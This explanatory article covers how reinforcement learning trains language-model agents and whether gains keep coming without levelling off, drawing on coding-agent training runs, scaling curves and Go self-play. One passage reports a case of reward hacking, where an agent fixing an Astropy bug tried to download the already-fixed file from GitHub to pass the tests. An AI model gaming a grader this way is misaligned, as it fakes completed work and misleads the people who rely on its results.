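# Whether reinforcement learning keeps improving AI agents without levelling off

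## How agents are trained by trial and error, and the argument for endless gains

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, made the method famous. AI companies now use it to train language models as agents that carry out many-step tasks, such as repairing software, operating websites and filling in spreadsheets. The agents practise in isolated computer systems called sandboxes, and automatic graders score most of what they do. So far, using more computing power ("compute") for this practice has brought higher scores. People who build and study these systems disagree about how long that can continue.

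### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The larger of the two models described in *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens. A model at this stage can continue a bug report fluently, but it has had no practice at fixing the bug. Developers usually then train it to imitate worked examples. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that it is hard to get enough good examples. Reinforcement learning avoids this shortage because it needs only a way to score what the model produces.

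Developers turn a model into an agent mostly by running it in a loop, as Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL*. The model writes some text, which may include a command to a tool. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model writes again, until it finishes or hits a limit. In earlier RL on language models, the model gave one response to one prompt and received one score. An agent takes many actions before it receives any score, it sees only part of the system it is working in, and its actions change what it finds there next.

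An environment is the simulated setting in which an agent acts, including the actions it allows. A task is one instruction in that environment together with a grader, the test, program or model that scores an attempt. A rollout is one complete attempt, from instruction to score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI. Their examples of environments include a code repository, an imitation Airbnb site and an Excel clone. The Excel clone might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one.

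Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an openly available model first by imitation and then by RL. The model initially solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and its main fault was writing commands in the wrong format. The team had it attempt each training task ten times, then trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed, which raised its score to about 20%. RL then raised it to 39%.

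### One bug, sixteen attempts

One of the repair tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* concerns Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. When a user removed a required column from a table of time-series data, the library printed a misleading error message. The agent is told to correct the message, and its sandbox holds Astropy's code from before the fix.

With tools like those Golubev and colleagues provided, an agent might start a rollout by searching the code for the text of the error, then open the file that contains it and read the check that triggers it. It might then replace a few lines with an edit command, run a short script to see the new message, and end the attempt with a submit command. Each rollout gets its own copy of the sandbox so that one agent's edits don't interfere with another's work.

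Then the grader runs its tests. Some fail on the broken code and must pass after the repair. Others already pass and must still pass afterwards, so that the agent cannot fix one thing by breaking another. Xiaomi's team checked such tests against the known correct fix and required the same results over eight reruns. In the simplest scheme, the score is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, so a partial fix earns nothing. A score of 1 does not always mean that the agent worked out the repair itself. In one attempt at this task, the agent tried to download the current version of the file from GitHub, which already contained the fix. Earning the score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking, and Xiaomi's team restricted the sandboxes' network access to prevent it.

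A single score of 1 reveals little about which behaviour to encourage, since the task may simply be easy. The usual remedy is to compare several attempts at the same task. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, sixteen rollouts from one instruction will take sixteen different paths. DeepSeek's researchers, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced the standard way of comparing them, the group-relative advantage:

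advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the Astropy bug succeed. The mean score is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, using the formula in *Dr. MAS* (2026), which divides by the number of rollouts. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The 16 advantages sum to zero. A success counts for more when successes are rarer. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +3.87.

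The training program now adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. Every token in a successful rollout becomes a little more likely in its context, in proportion to +1.73, and every token in a failed one becomes a little less likely, in proportion to −0.58. This is crude, because a successful rollout may contain a pointless detour, which gets the same +1.73 as the edit that fixed the bug. The method works because useful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures, so the effects of accidental steps tend to cancel out over many groups. The changes are also small by design. *DAPO* (2025), a paper by ByteDance researchers, gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which the usual limit allows to rise only to 0.012 in one update.

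Progress therefore takes many attempts. Each training step in *MiMo-V2.6* uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts in total, averaging more than 100,000 tokens each.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's researchers, leaves out the formula's division by the standard deviation. Without it, the numbers above would be +0.75 and −0.25. The researchers drop the division because it can magnify trivial differences. If all sixteen attempts are correct, but eight score 1.00 and eight score 0.99 because of a small style penalty, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the group had failed.

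### When a group teaches nothing

If all sixteen attempts pass, or all sixteen fail, every score equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, with or without the division, and the weights do not change, although the rollouts use as much compute as any others.

How often this happens depends on the pass rate p, the share of rollouts that succeed. The chance that a group of 16 contains both outcomes is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. At a pass rate of 2%, this is about 28%, so nearly three groups in four are wasted. One could instead keep sampling until both outcomes have appeared, which takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

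| Pass rate | Groups of 16 with both outcomes | Average attempts until both appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 28% | 50 |
| 10% | 81% | 10 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 90% | 81% | 10 |
| 98% | 28% | 50 |

A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it, and successful training raises that rate, so training gradually uses up its tasks. A task that is too hard in the first week may be useful in the second and too easy to teach the model anything by the fourth. In ByteDance's training run on mathematics problems, the share that the model solved on every attempt kept growing. The team responded by drawing extra problems and discarding those that the model always solved or always failed, until each batch was full of problems with mixed results. Adding this step to their other improvements raised the model's score on a competition mathematics test from 42 to 50.

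Discarding keeps the updates useful, but the discarded attempts still take compute to generate. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such a filter identifies a useless group only after the model has generated it, and proposes predicting the difficulty beforehand. The waste is greater with agents than with mathematics problems. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, scoring each attempt at a coding task requires starting a sandbox and running a test suite after tens or hundreds of tool calls.

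Developers now remove tasks from training once the agent solves them often enough. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a task to have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, before they included it, and one suggested discarding it at around 70%. *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes tasks at an 80% pass rate but keeps those that are too hard for now. In the second stage of their training, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that the agent solved two-thirds of the time, as well as tasks it had never solved. At a 70% pass rate, almost every group of 16 rollouts still contains a failure, so the task still provides a training signal. Developers discard such tasks because they judge that harder ones make better use of the same compute.

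Developers can get more training out of a task that an agent has already mastered. For some tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi's team multiplies the test result by marks for the quality of the code and of the agent's working methods, so sixteen passing attempts can still receive different scores. A failed attempt still scores zero, so this grading doesn't help with tasks the agent can't yet solve. Another option is to stop comparing attempts within a group. Wolfe reports that GLM-5.2's developers returned to an older method in which a second model, the critic, predicts the score, and the agent is trained on the difference between the predicted and actual scores. But once the agent is certain to succeed, a good critic predicts that success, which leaves no difference to train on.

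An agent can eventually learn tasks that are now beyond it if practice on easier ones builds the skills they require. One interviewee described a suitable mixture as some tasks with a success rate of 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, with those at 0% becoming learnable after a number of training steps. RL therefore needs a supply of tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, and these must get harder as the agent improves. Self-play provides this automatically because the opponent is a copy of the player and improves at the same rate, whereas a fixed task, such as repairing a bug in Astropy, stays the same as the agent gets better.

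### Five premises

The case for expecting the gains to go on can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. In games, playing strength kept rising with training.
2. RL on sandboxed tasks also raises scores steadily as compute grows.
3. Developers can supply fresh tasks of suitable difficulty as the agent improves.
4. The gains reach work outside the sandbox.
5. The next increases in compute are affordable for what they buy.

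Therefore the gains will continue.

This argument is an extrapolation. The first two premises describe what has happened. The other three state the conditions under which the past would be a fair guide to the future and the result would be worth having.

The first premise is the least disputed on the facts. People disagree about whether it is relevant, because a game has fixed rules, a clear winner and a ready-made opponent, and most office work has none of these.

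Recent training runs lend the second premise some support. Over a run that cost $2.6 million, the larger MiMo model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. This doesn't show when the gains will level off, though, and researchers also disagree about what the gains consist of. According to a growing literature described by Cursor's researchers, RL mostly makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already find occasionally. On that view, the average score rises while the best of many attempts barely improves, but in Cursor's own run both went up.

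There are several doubts about the third premise, which bears directly on the vanishing signal. Barber and Denain's interviewees described maintaining quality while producing more tasks as the main bottleneck, separate from the cost of each task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, warn of diminishing returns from merely adding more and more varied environments. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* argues that better environments will probably not push progress above its existing trend, but that progress should continue at a reasonably steady rate.

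Even people who sell coding agents disagree about the fourth premise. Cursor's researchers find that scores on public benchmarks often track real usefulness only loosely. In their internal test, drawn from their engineers' actual sessions, the median task description is 390 characters long and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Two widely used public benchmarks have descriptions several times as long and solutions of 7 to 10 lines. Xiaomi's team, however, tested its model in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) kept out of training, and the average pass rate rose from about 50% to 66%. This is evidence that improvement transfers to conditions unlike those of training, although the test problems were the same in every harness.

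The fifth premise depends on arithmetic that both sides can accept. If growth is log-linear, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. At constant prices, a $2.6 million run would have to grow to $26 million for the first such gain and to $260 million for the second. Optimists expect either that the later points will be worth the higher price or that compute will become cheap enough to offset it, while sceptics doubt both.

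## What counts as levelling off

A training curve plots an agent's score against the compute used to train it. People call a flat curve a plateau, but it has at least four possible causes. The agent may have reached the best score that more training can produce, which is the only one of the four that rules out further gains. It may still be improving, with each point taking more compute than the last. It may already pass everything in the test that anyone can pass. Or the training run may have gone wrong.

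### Four causes of a flat curve

The board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, gives a clear example of a true ceiling. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex using AlphaZero, a self-play method. Jones measured their strength in Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The best models gained about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute. The gains stopped when the models matched a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, because no player can improve on perfect play.

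A curve can also look flat because each further gain takes more training steps than the last. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Muse Spark's pass rate on training tasks grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps, so each tenfold increase in steps added the same number of points. The curve therefore appears to level off on an ordinary chart, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold increase the same width.

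Sometimes an agent improves but the test can't measure it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark (a standard test) saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest level the test seems to allow. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. That count depends heavily on how they estimated the noise in the scores. They treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. With the actual number, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but more than four-fifths moved into a different saturation band.

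The highest reachable score may also be well below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues cite the example of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs on which Golubev and colleagues tested their agent. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct fixes, so even an agent that fixed every bug would have lost marks.

Finally, reward may level off because the training run is unstable. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes training an agent that researches questions over many steps. Its reward stopped rising while its entropy, a measure of how varied a model's choices are, fell sharply. The agent was repeating a narrow set of research methods, so further updates improved it little. The developers went back to an earlier saved version, encouraged more varied choices and resumed training, and the reward rose to a new plateau. If they had stopped at the first plateau, they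 might have mistaken it for the agent's limit.

Too much variety can also do damage. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), small models practising household, shopping and search tasks became more erratic once their reward had flattened, and one model's reward on the shopping tasks then dropped abruptly. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) found similar drops in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and traced them to the model starting to confuse the markers that open and close a tool call. Training it on more tool-use examples before RL made its reward curve smooth. These models are far smaller than commercial agents, so the experiments don't show how often large runs fail this way. However, Meta also describes large-scale RL as notoriously prone to instability.

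### Three shapes of curve

To forecast a run, researchers usually fit a curve to the scores so far and extend it. They mostly choose among three shapes.

In a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies another quantity by a fixed factor. For a score with a ceiling, that quantity is the remaining distance to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.60 and each tenfold increase in compute halves the distance, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.50, then 0.55, then 0.575. A measure without a ceiling can itself grow by a fixed factor each time.

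A log-linear curve is a straight line in log compute, with no ceiling in its formula.

An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), write it as:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

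- R is the score after an amount of compute C.
- R0 is the score at the start.
- A is the ceiling, so A − R0 is the most that training can add.
- Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain.
- B sets the steepness. With B = 1, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute. With B = 2, it takes 9 times as much.

A run with R0 = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours has a possible gain of A − R0 = 0.40. At 1,000 GPU-hours, Cmid/C is 10, so the run has made 1/11 of that gain and scores 0.20 + 0.036 = 0.236. At 10,000 GPU-hours, it has made half the gain and scores 0.400. At 100,000 GPU-hours, it has made 10/11 of the gain and scores 0.564.

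Each of the two tenfold increases added 0.164, so the three scores lie on a straight line in log compute. Extending that line gives 0.727 at 1,000,000 GPU-hours, but the actual score would be 0.596. The table also includes another S-curve, with R0 = 0, A = 0.80 and B ≈ 0.377, which passes through the same three points.

| GPU-hours | S-curve with ceiling 0.60 | S-curve with ceiling 0.80 | Straight line |
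|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 100,000 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.596 | 0.680 | 0.727 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.600 | 0.745 | 0.891 |

These shapes look similar over part of their range. An S-curve is nearly a straight line in log compute around its midpoint, and it behaves like a power law far above it. In the first S-curve, for example, one tenfold increase in compute in that upper range shrinks the distance to the ceiling from 0.036 to 0.004. Choosing the wrong shape can still give a badly wrong estimate of the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, they got a ceiling of 1.0, but the run levelled off near 0.65.

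### What a straight stretch can show

A straight stretch shows that scores rose at a steady rate with compute over the range measured. If the measurements are frequent, it is also evidence that the ceiling is not very close. Three widely spaced points are not enough to show this. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the first run in the table has only 0.036 left to gain, although its three scores line up perfectly. More frequent testing would have shown the slowdown, because by that point the slope of the curve has fallen to a third of its steepest value.

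If a model is still far from levelling off, even frequent measurements cannot show exactly where its ceiling is. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports fitting a levelling-off curve to results from four small language models as they learned to reason further ahead. The data gave a firm lower bound for each ceiling, but only a loose upper bound for the two models furthest from levelling off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the available runs were too short to determine A, the ceiling of the S-curve, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the part of the curve they had.

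*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real experiment much like the worked example. The researchers trained one copy of an open 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Over the first 200 steps, a straight line and an S-curve fitted the scores almost equally well. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run bent towards a plateau, and the straight line overestimated its scores by a growing margin.

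So the same model, trained by the same method, followed the straight line in one run and the S-curve in the other, and the early scores gave little indication of which curve it would follow. Doubling the compute is also a modest test, because the argument for continued gains depends on the trend holding over several tenfold increases.

### How the yardstick changes the picture

The straight line in the table reaches 0.891 at 10 million GPU-hours. Another tenfold increase in GPU-hours would take it to 1.055, but a pass rate can't exceed 1. Any log-linear rise in pass rate must therefore end, however good the agent becomes. Elo has no fixed maximum, because a new player can be stronger than the current best until someone plays perfectly.

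The same progress can look different on the two measures. Suppose an agent gains 241 Elo with every tenfold increase in compute and starts evenly matched with a fixed opponent. It wins 50% of its matches at first, then 80%, 94% and 98.5% after successive increases. Its rating rises by the same amount each time, but its win rate flattens. The win rate follows the S-curve formula exactly, with R0 = 0, A = 1 and B = 241/400, or about 0.6. A fixed set of tasks is like a fixed opponent in this respect, so a pass rate that flattens near 100% is weak evidence that the agent has stopped improving.

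The figure of 241 comes from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind study published in October 2026. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues wanted a measure that would let them forecast large training runs from small ones. They trained agents from scratch in two video games, Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game with fighting and dungeons. Both games generate new levels automatically. Researchers usually score such agents by mean episode return, the average total reward per play-through.

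Neither game has a second player, so the researchers constructed matches. They reserved 1,024 game instances for testing and ran every agent on all of them. On each instance, the agent with the higher return beat the other, and equal returns counted as half a win each. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings, setting the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

For each compute budget, the researchers trained networks of several sizes, ten times each, and estimated the best rating achievable with that budget. They fitted a straight line to the estimates for budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), then compared its predictions with runs that used 10 and 100 times the largest of these budgets.

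| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted gain per tenfold compute | 241 Elo | 224 Elo |
| 10¹⁸ FLOPs: predicted, actual | 1,152, 1,111 | 2,043, 2,088 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOPs: predicted, actual | 1,393, 1,312 | 2,267, 2,186 |

Mean episode return was a much worse guide. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the smaller runs well but predicted the larger ones poorly. In Craftax, it did not fit even the smaller runs. The researchers' explanation is that the size of a reward does not necessarily reflect how much an agent has learned. Early in training, for instance, the Craftax agents learned to fight enemies, then mostly stopped as they learned to enter the first dungeon for a larger reward.

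The Elo forecasts were good, but at the largest budget both agents rated about 80 points below them, so an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one in about 61% of matches. This gap may be the start of a slowdown. Among networks sized by the same rule, the last tenfold increase in budget added 210 Elo in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, compared with the fitted 224. One larger budget isn't enough to tell whether the cause was noise, a poor choice of network size or a real slowdown. The Craftax agent still set a record on the game's benchmark, scoring 54.0% compared with the previous best published result of 20.6%.

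Elo has drawbacks too. It only ranks agents relative to one another and does not measure what any of them can do, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The Hex results show that it also does not remove a real ceiling.

Task length is the other common measure without a fixed maximum. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert takes. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, which the model may finish in minutes.

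However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could therefore rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that, even if the underlying rate of improvement stayed the same.

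### Fixed tasks and renewed tasks

The time-horizon measurements also show that a test can become too easy to measure progress while models keep improving. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, followed in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update added far longer tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

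METR's results are evidence of continued progress, but RL is only one possible cause. METR compares successive commercial models, whose developers change pre-training, model size and much else between releases. METR also updated only its test, whereas continued RL needs new training tasks.

"No plateau" can mean that the pass rate on a fixed set of tasks is still rising, which cannot continue past 100%. It can also mean that, as developers keep replacing mastered tasks with harder ones, each further tenfold increase in compute still brings a worthwhile improvement in what the agent can do. The forecast of continued gains depends on this second meaning, so it can hold even if scores on a fixed set level off, and rising scores on a fixed set do little to support it.

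Training curves are harder to read when developers keep replacing the tasks. If they replace tasks as fast as the agent masters them, its pass rate on the current set may stay near 40% for months even though the agent is improving, just as a chess player who always faces equally strong opponents wins about half the time. Tracking progress then requires a common scale, such as matches between older and newer agents or a separate test hard enough that scores can keep rising.

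Automatically generated tasks are not necessarily harder than earlier ones. Starpilot can generate endless new levels, which stops an agent from memorising the old ones, but a new level may require no more skill than the last. In Hex, Jones could create room for improvement just by enlarging the board, and the rules still determined who had won. Each added row and column widened the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 Elo and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Software repair has no equivalent of board size, so developers have to find or build harder bugs, along with tests to check whether a repair is correct.

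## How self-play in Go and other games kept improving

The evidence for the first premise, that playing strength in games kept rising with training, comes mostly from Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the grid than the other. No computer could check all the possible games, so a player has to judge positions long before the outcome is clear. Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind built several programs that learned to do this, and by 2017 it could train them without human games.

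### From imitation to self-play

The first program, AlphaGo, started by imitating people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network gives every legal move a probability, and it learned to predict the human player's move 57% of the time. It then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and the team adjusted it to make moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely, much as developers now train language-model agents. The adjusted network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people.

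The team also trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. AlphaGo used both kinds of network to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. The 2015 version used search to help choose moves during matches, but not to train the policy network.

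In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, moved the search into the training loop. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and the rules of the game, then repeated these steps:

1. A single network takes in the board and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates.
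3. The program chooses a move according to how many simulations went through each candidate. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's choices and its estimate of the winner moves towards the actual result.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next 25,000 games.

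Within a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through that move.
- P is the probability the network gave the move.
- N is the number of simulations that have chosen any move from this position, and n is the number that have chosen this one.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

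The search therefore starts by simulating the moves that the network rates highly. As a move is simulated more, its bonus shrinks, and the choice depends more and more on what the search found by looking ahead.

Suppose the network gives three candidate moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The second turns out to lead to better positions, so the search divides its 1,600 simulations into 400, 1,120 and 80. These shares, 25%, 70% and 5%, become the training targets. Training reduces the mismatch −Σ π ln p, where π is a move's share of the simulations and p is the network's probability for it. The mismatch here is 1.10, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the shares. After training, the next search starts with better guesses, so the same 1,600 simulations can find stronger moves.

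Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Their program, AlphaZero, dropped the 400-game test and kept updating one network. It used the same settings for all three games, but the team trained a separate copy from scratch for each.

### How far strength rose, and where it slowed

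AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and generated 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. The team then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, on 29 million games, and rated it against its predecessors with five seconds of thinking time per move.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | 3,144 |
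| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

DeepMind's papers plot the training curves but don't give a point at which they flattened. AlphaZero's match results allow a rough estimate of how much it improved late in training. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on each game. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after 300,000 steps. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. That is 64% of the points, or a lead of about 100 Elo, so the last 400,000 steps added only about 100 Elo. In shogi, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Elmo after 110,000 steps and finished about 400 Elo ahead. These estimates are loose because the matches allowed a minute per move, while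 the training curves used one second. Frequent draws between strong players also compress chess ratings, as Silver and colleagues point out.

In Jones's experiments with Hex, the networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and each one's strength followed an S-curve that ended in a plateau. The line of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, which ends at perfect play, shows the best result that any network achieved at each level of compute, so a developer has to keep switching to larger networks to stay on it. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similar pattern in the board games Connect Four and Pentago, where Elo grew with the logarithm of network size until perfect play limited further gains.

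In Hex, a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, though this may be a coincidence. Results on small boards predicted how much compute larger boards would need. A network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength, though the search always had to cover at least one position.

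Nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full-sized Go board, or how far the best programs are from it. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) studied this gap in KataGo, an open-source program, using endgame puzzles that another program can solve exactly. KataGo also provides the longest public record of self-play in Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a 19-day run on fewer than 30 GPUs, which started with a small network and switched to a larger one three times. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the compute.

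A later run of about five months matched the 19-day run's strength in about two weeks and finished more than 700 Elo above it, according to KataGo's own history of its training. Volunteers then resumed the training to see how much further KataGo could improve. By 2024 they had contributed almost 60 million KataGo games, twice as many as AlphaGo Zero played in 40 days. In April 2026 KataGo's developers began using a new large network for self-play, and in July they released models built on transformers, the network design behind language models. The developers describe these models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

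The claim that the curves never levelled off is therefore wrong for individual networks and for games small enough to play perfectly. It is closer to true for Go as a whole, where strength was still rising seven years after Wu's first paper. However, part of that rise came from larger networks and better designs, so it does not show how much additional self-play alone would have helped. KataGo's ratings may also be slightly too high because its networks play only one another.

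### What the gains depended on

Agents kept improving through self-play in these games partly because they had an opponent of equal strength, a simulator identical to the game, an exact score and a search that improved on the network's own moves.

In self-play, each side wins about half its games, whether it is a beginner or a champion. If AlphaGo Zero had played only against AlphaGo Lee, it would have lost every game at first. The network would have learned to predict defeat from every position, which would have left the search with no basis for choosing between moves. If it had somehow kept improving, within a few days it would have won every game, and the network would have learned to predict victory from every position, which would have caused the same problem.

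Playing an equally strong opponent can still leave a program's weaknesses unexplored. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found that opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, could beat it. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, ordinary self-play also left Go programs unable to solve one famous problem, so KataGo's developer trained the program on that problem alone for a week. A program's Elo rating against related programs can therefore keep rising while it remains weak in positions they rarely reach. Elo cannot capture this well because, as Jones notes, it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

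DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, against a league of opponents. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher, explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Building AlphaGo from scratch* that developers train one agent to beat a particular fixed opponent, do the same for other opponents in the league, and then train a single agent to imitate all the winning responses. A league takes more computing power than simple self-play, but it exposes the agent to more styles of play.

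Because Go consists entirely of its rules, the simulator let AlphaGo Zero practise the same game it would later play in matches and work out the exact result of any move without making it. If the simulator had contained a mistake about when stones are captured, more training would have made AlphaGo Zero better at a slightly different game. StarCraft II has a milder version of this problem. Jang notes that developers don't fully control the game's software, which makes it hard to explore a tree of future positions.

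Even in Go, scoring games exactly took some work. Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, and the usual scoring rules are not well defined if play stops before the boundaries are settled. DeepMind therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position, and used Chinese rules for matches. No person had to judge any of the 29 million self-play games. If the scoring had been wrong in some predictable kind of position, self-play would have made such positions more common, because reaching them would have counted as winning.

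Errors can also enter through the network's own estimates. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang gives the example of programs that always resign when a loss looks likely. The network then no longer trains on late positions and gradually gets worse at evaluating them. Its errors on those positions pass back up the search tree, and the search may recommend worse moves than the network would have chosen alone. Jang suggests playing 10% of games to the end. AlphaGo Zero's developers also did this, to check how often it resigned games it could have won.

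### How much the search contributed

AlphaGo Zero's search suggested an improvement at each turn, so the program could learn from every move, even in games it lost. Jang illustrates the difficulty of learning only from wins with two almost identical programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games because it found a single better move in one of them. A method that reinforces all the winner's moves would have to pick out that move from among thousands that made no difference.

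Search also made the program much stronger during matches. AlphaGo Zero with search was rated 2,130 Elo points above its network playing alone. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Self-play can also work without a tree search. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, and AlphaStar both learned mainly from their own games in this way. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) extended the approach to Go with a program called QZero, which learns to estimate the value of each move from its stored games, using its own estimates for the positions that follow. The first three attempts to train it failed because the network soon gave every move the same value. Three further attempts all succeeded after the researchers first trained the network on the final results of games, so an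 exact score was essential to the method even without search.

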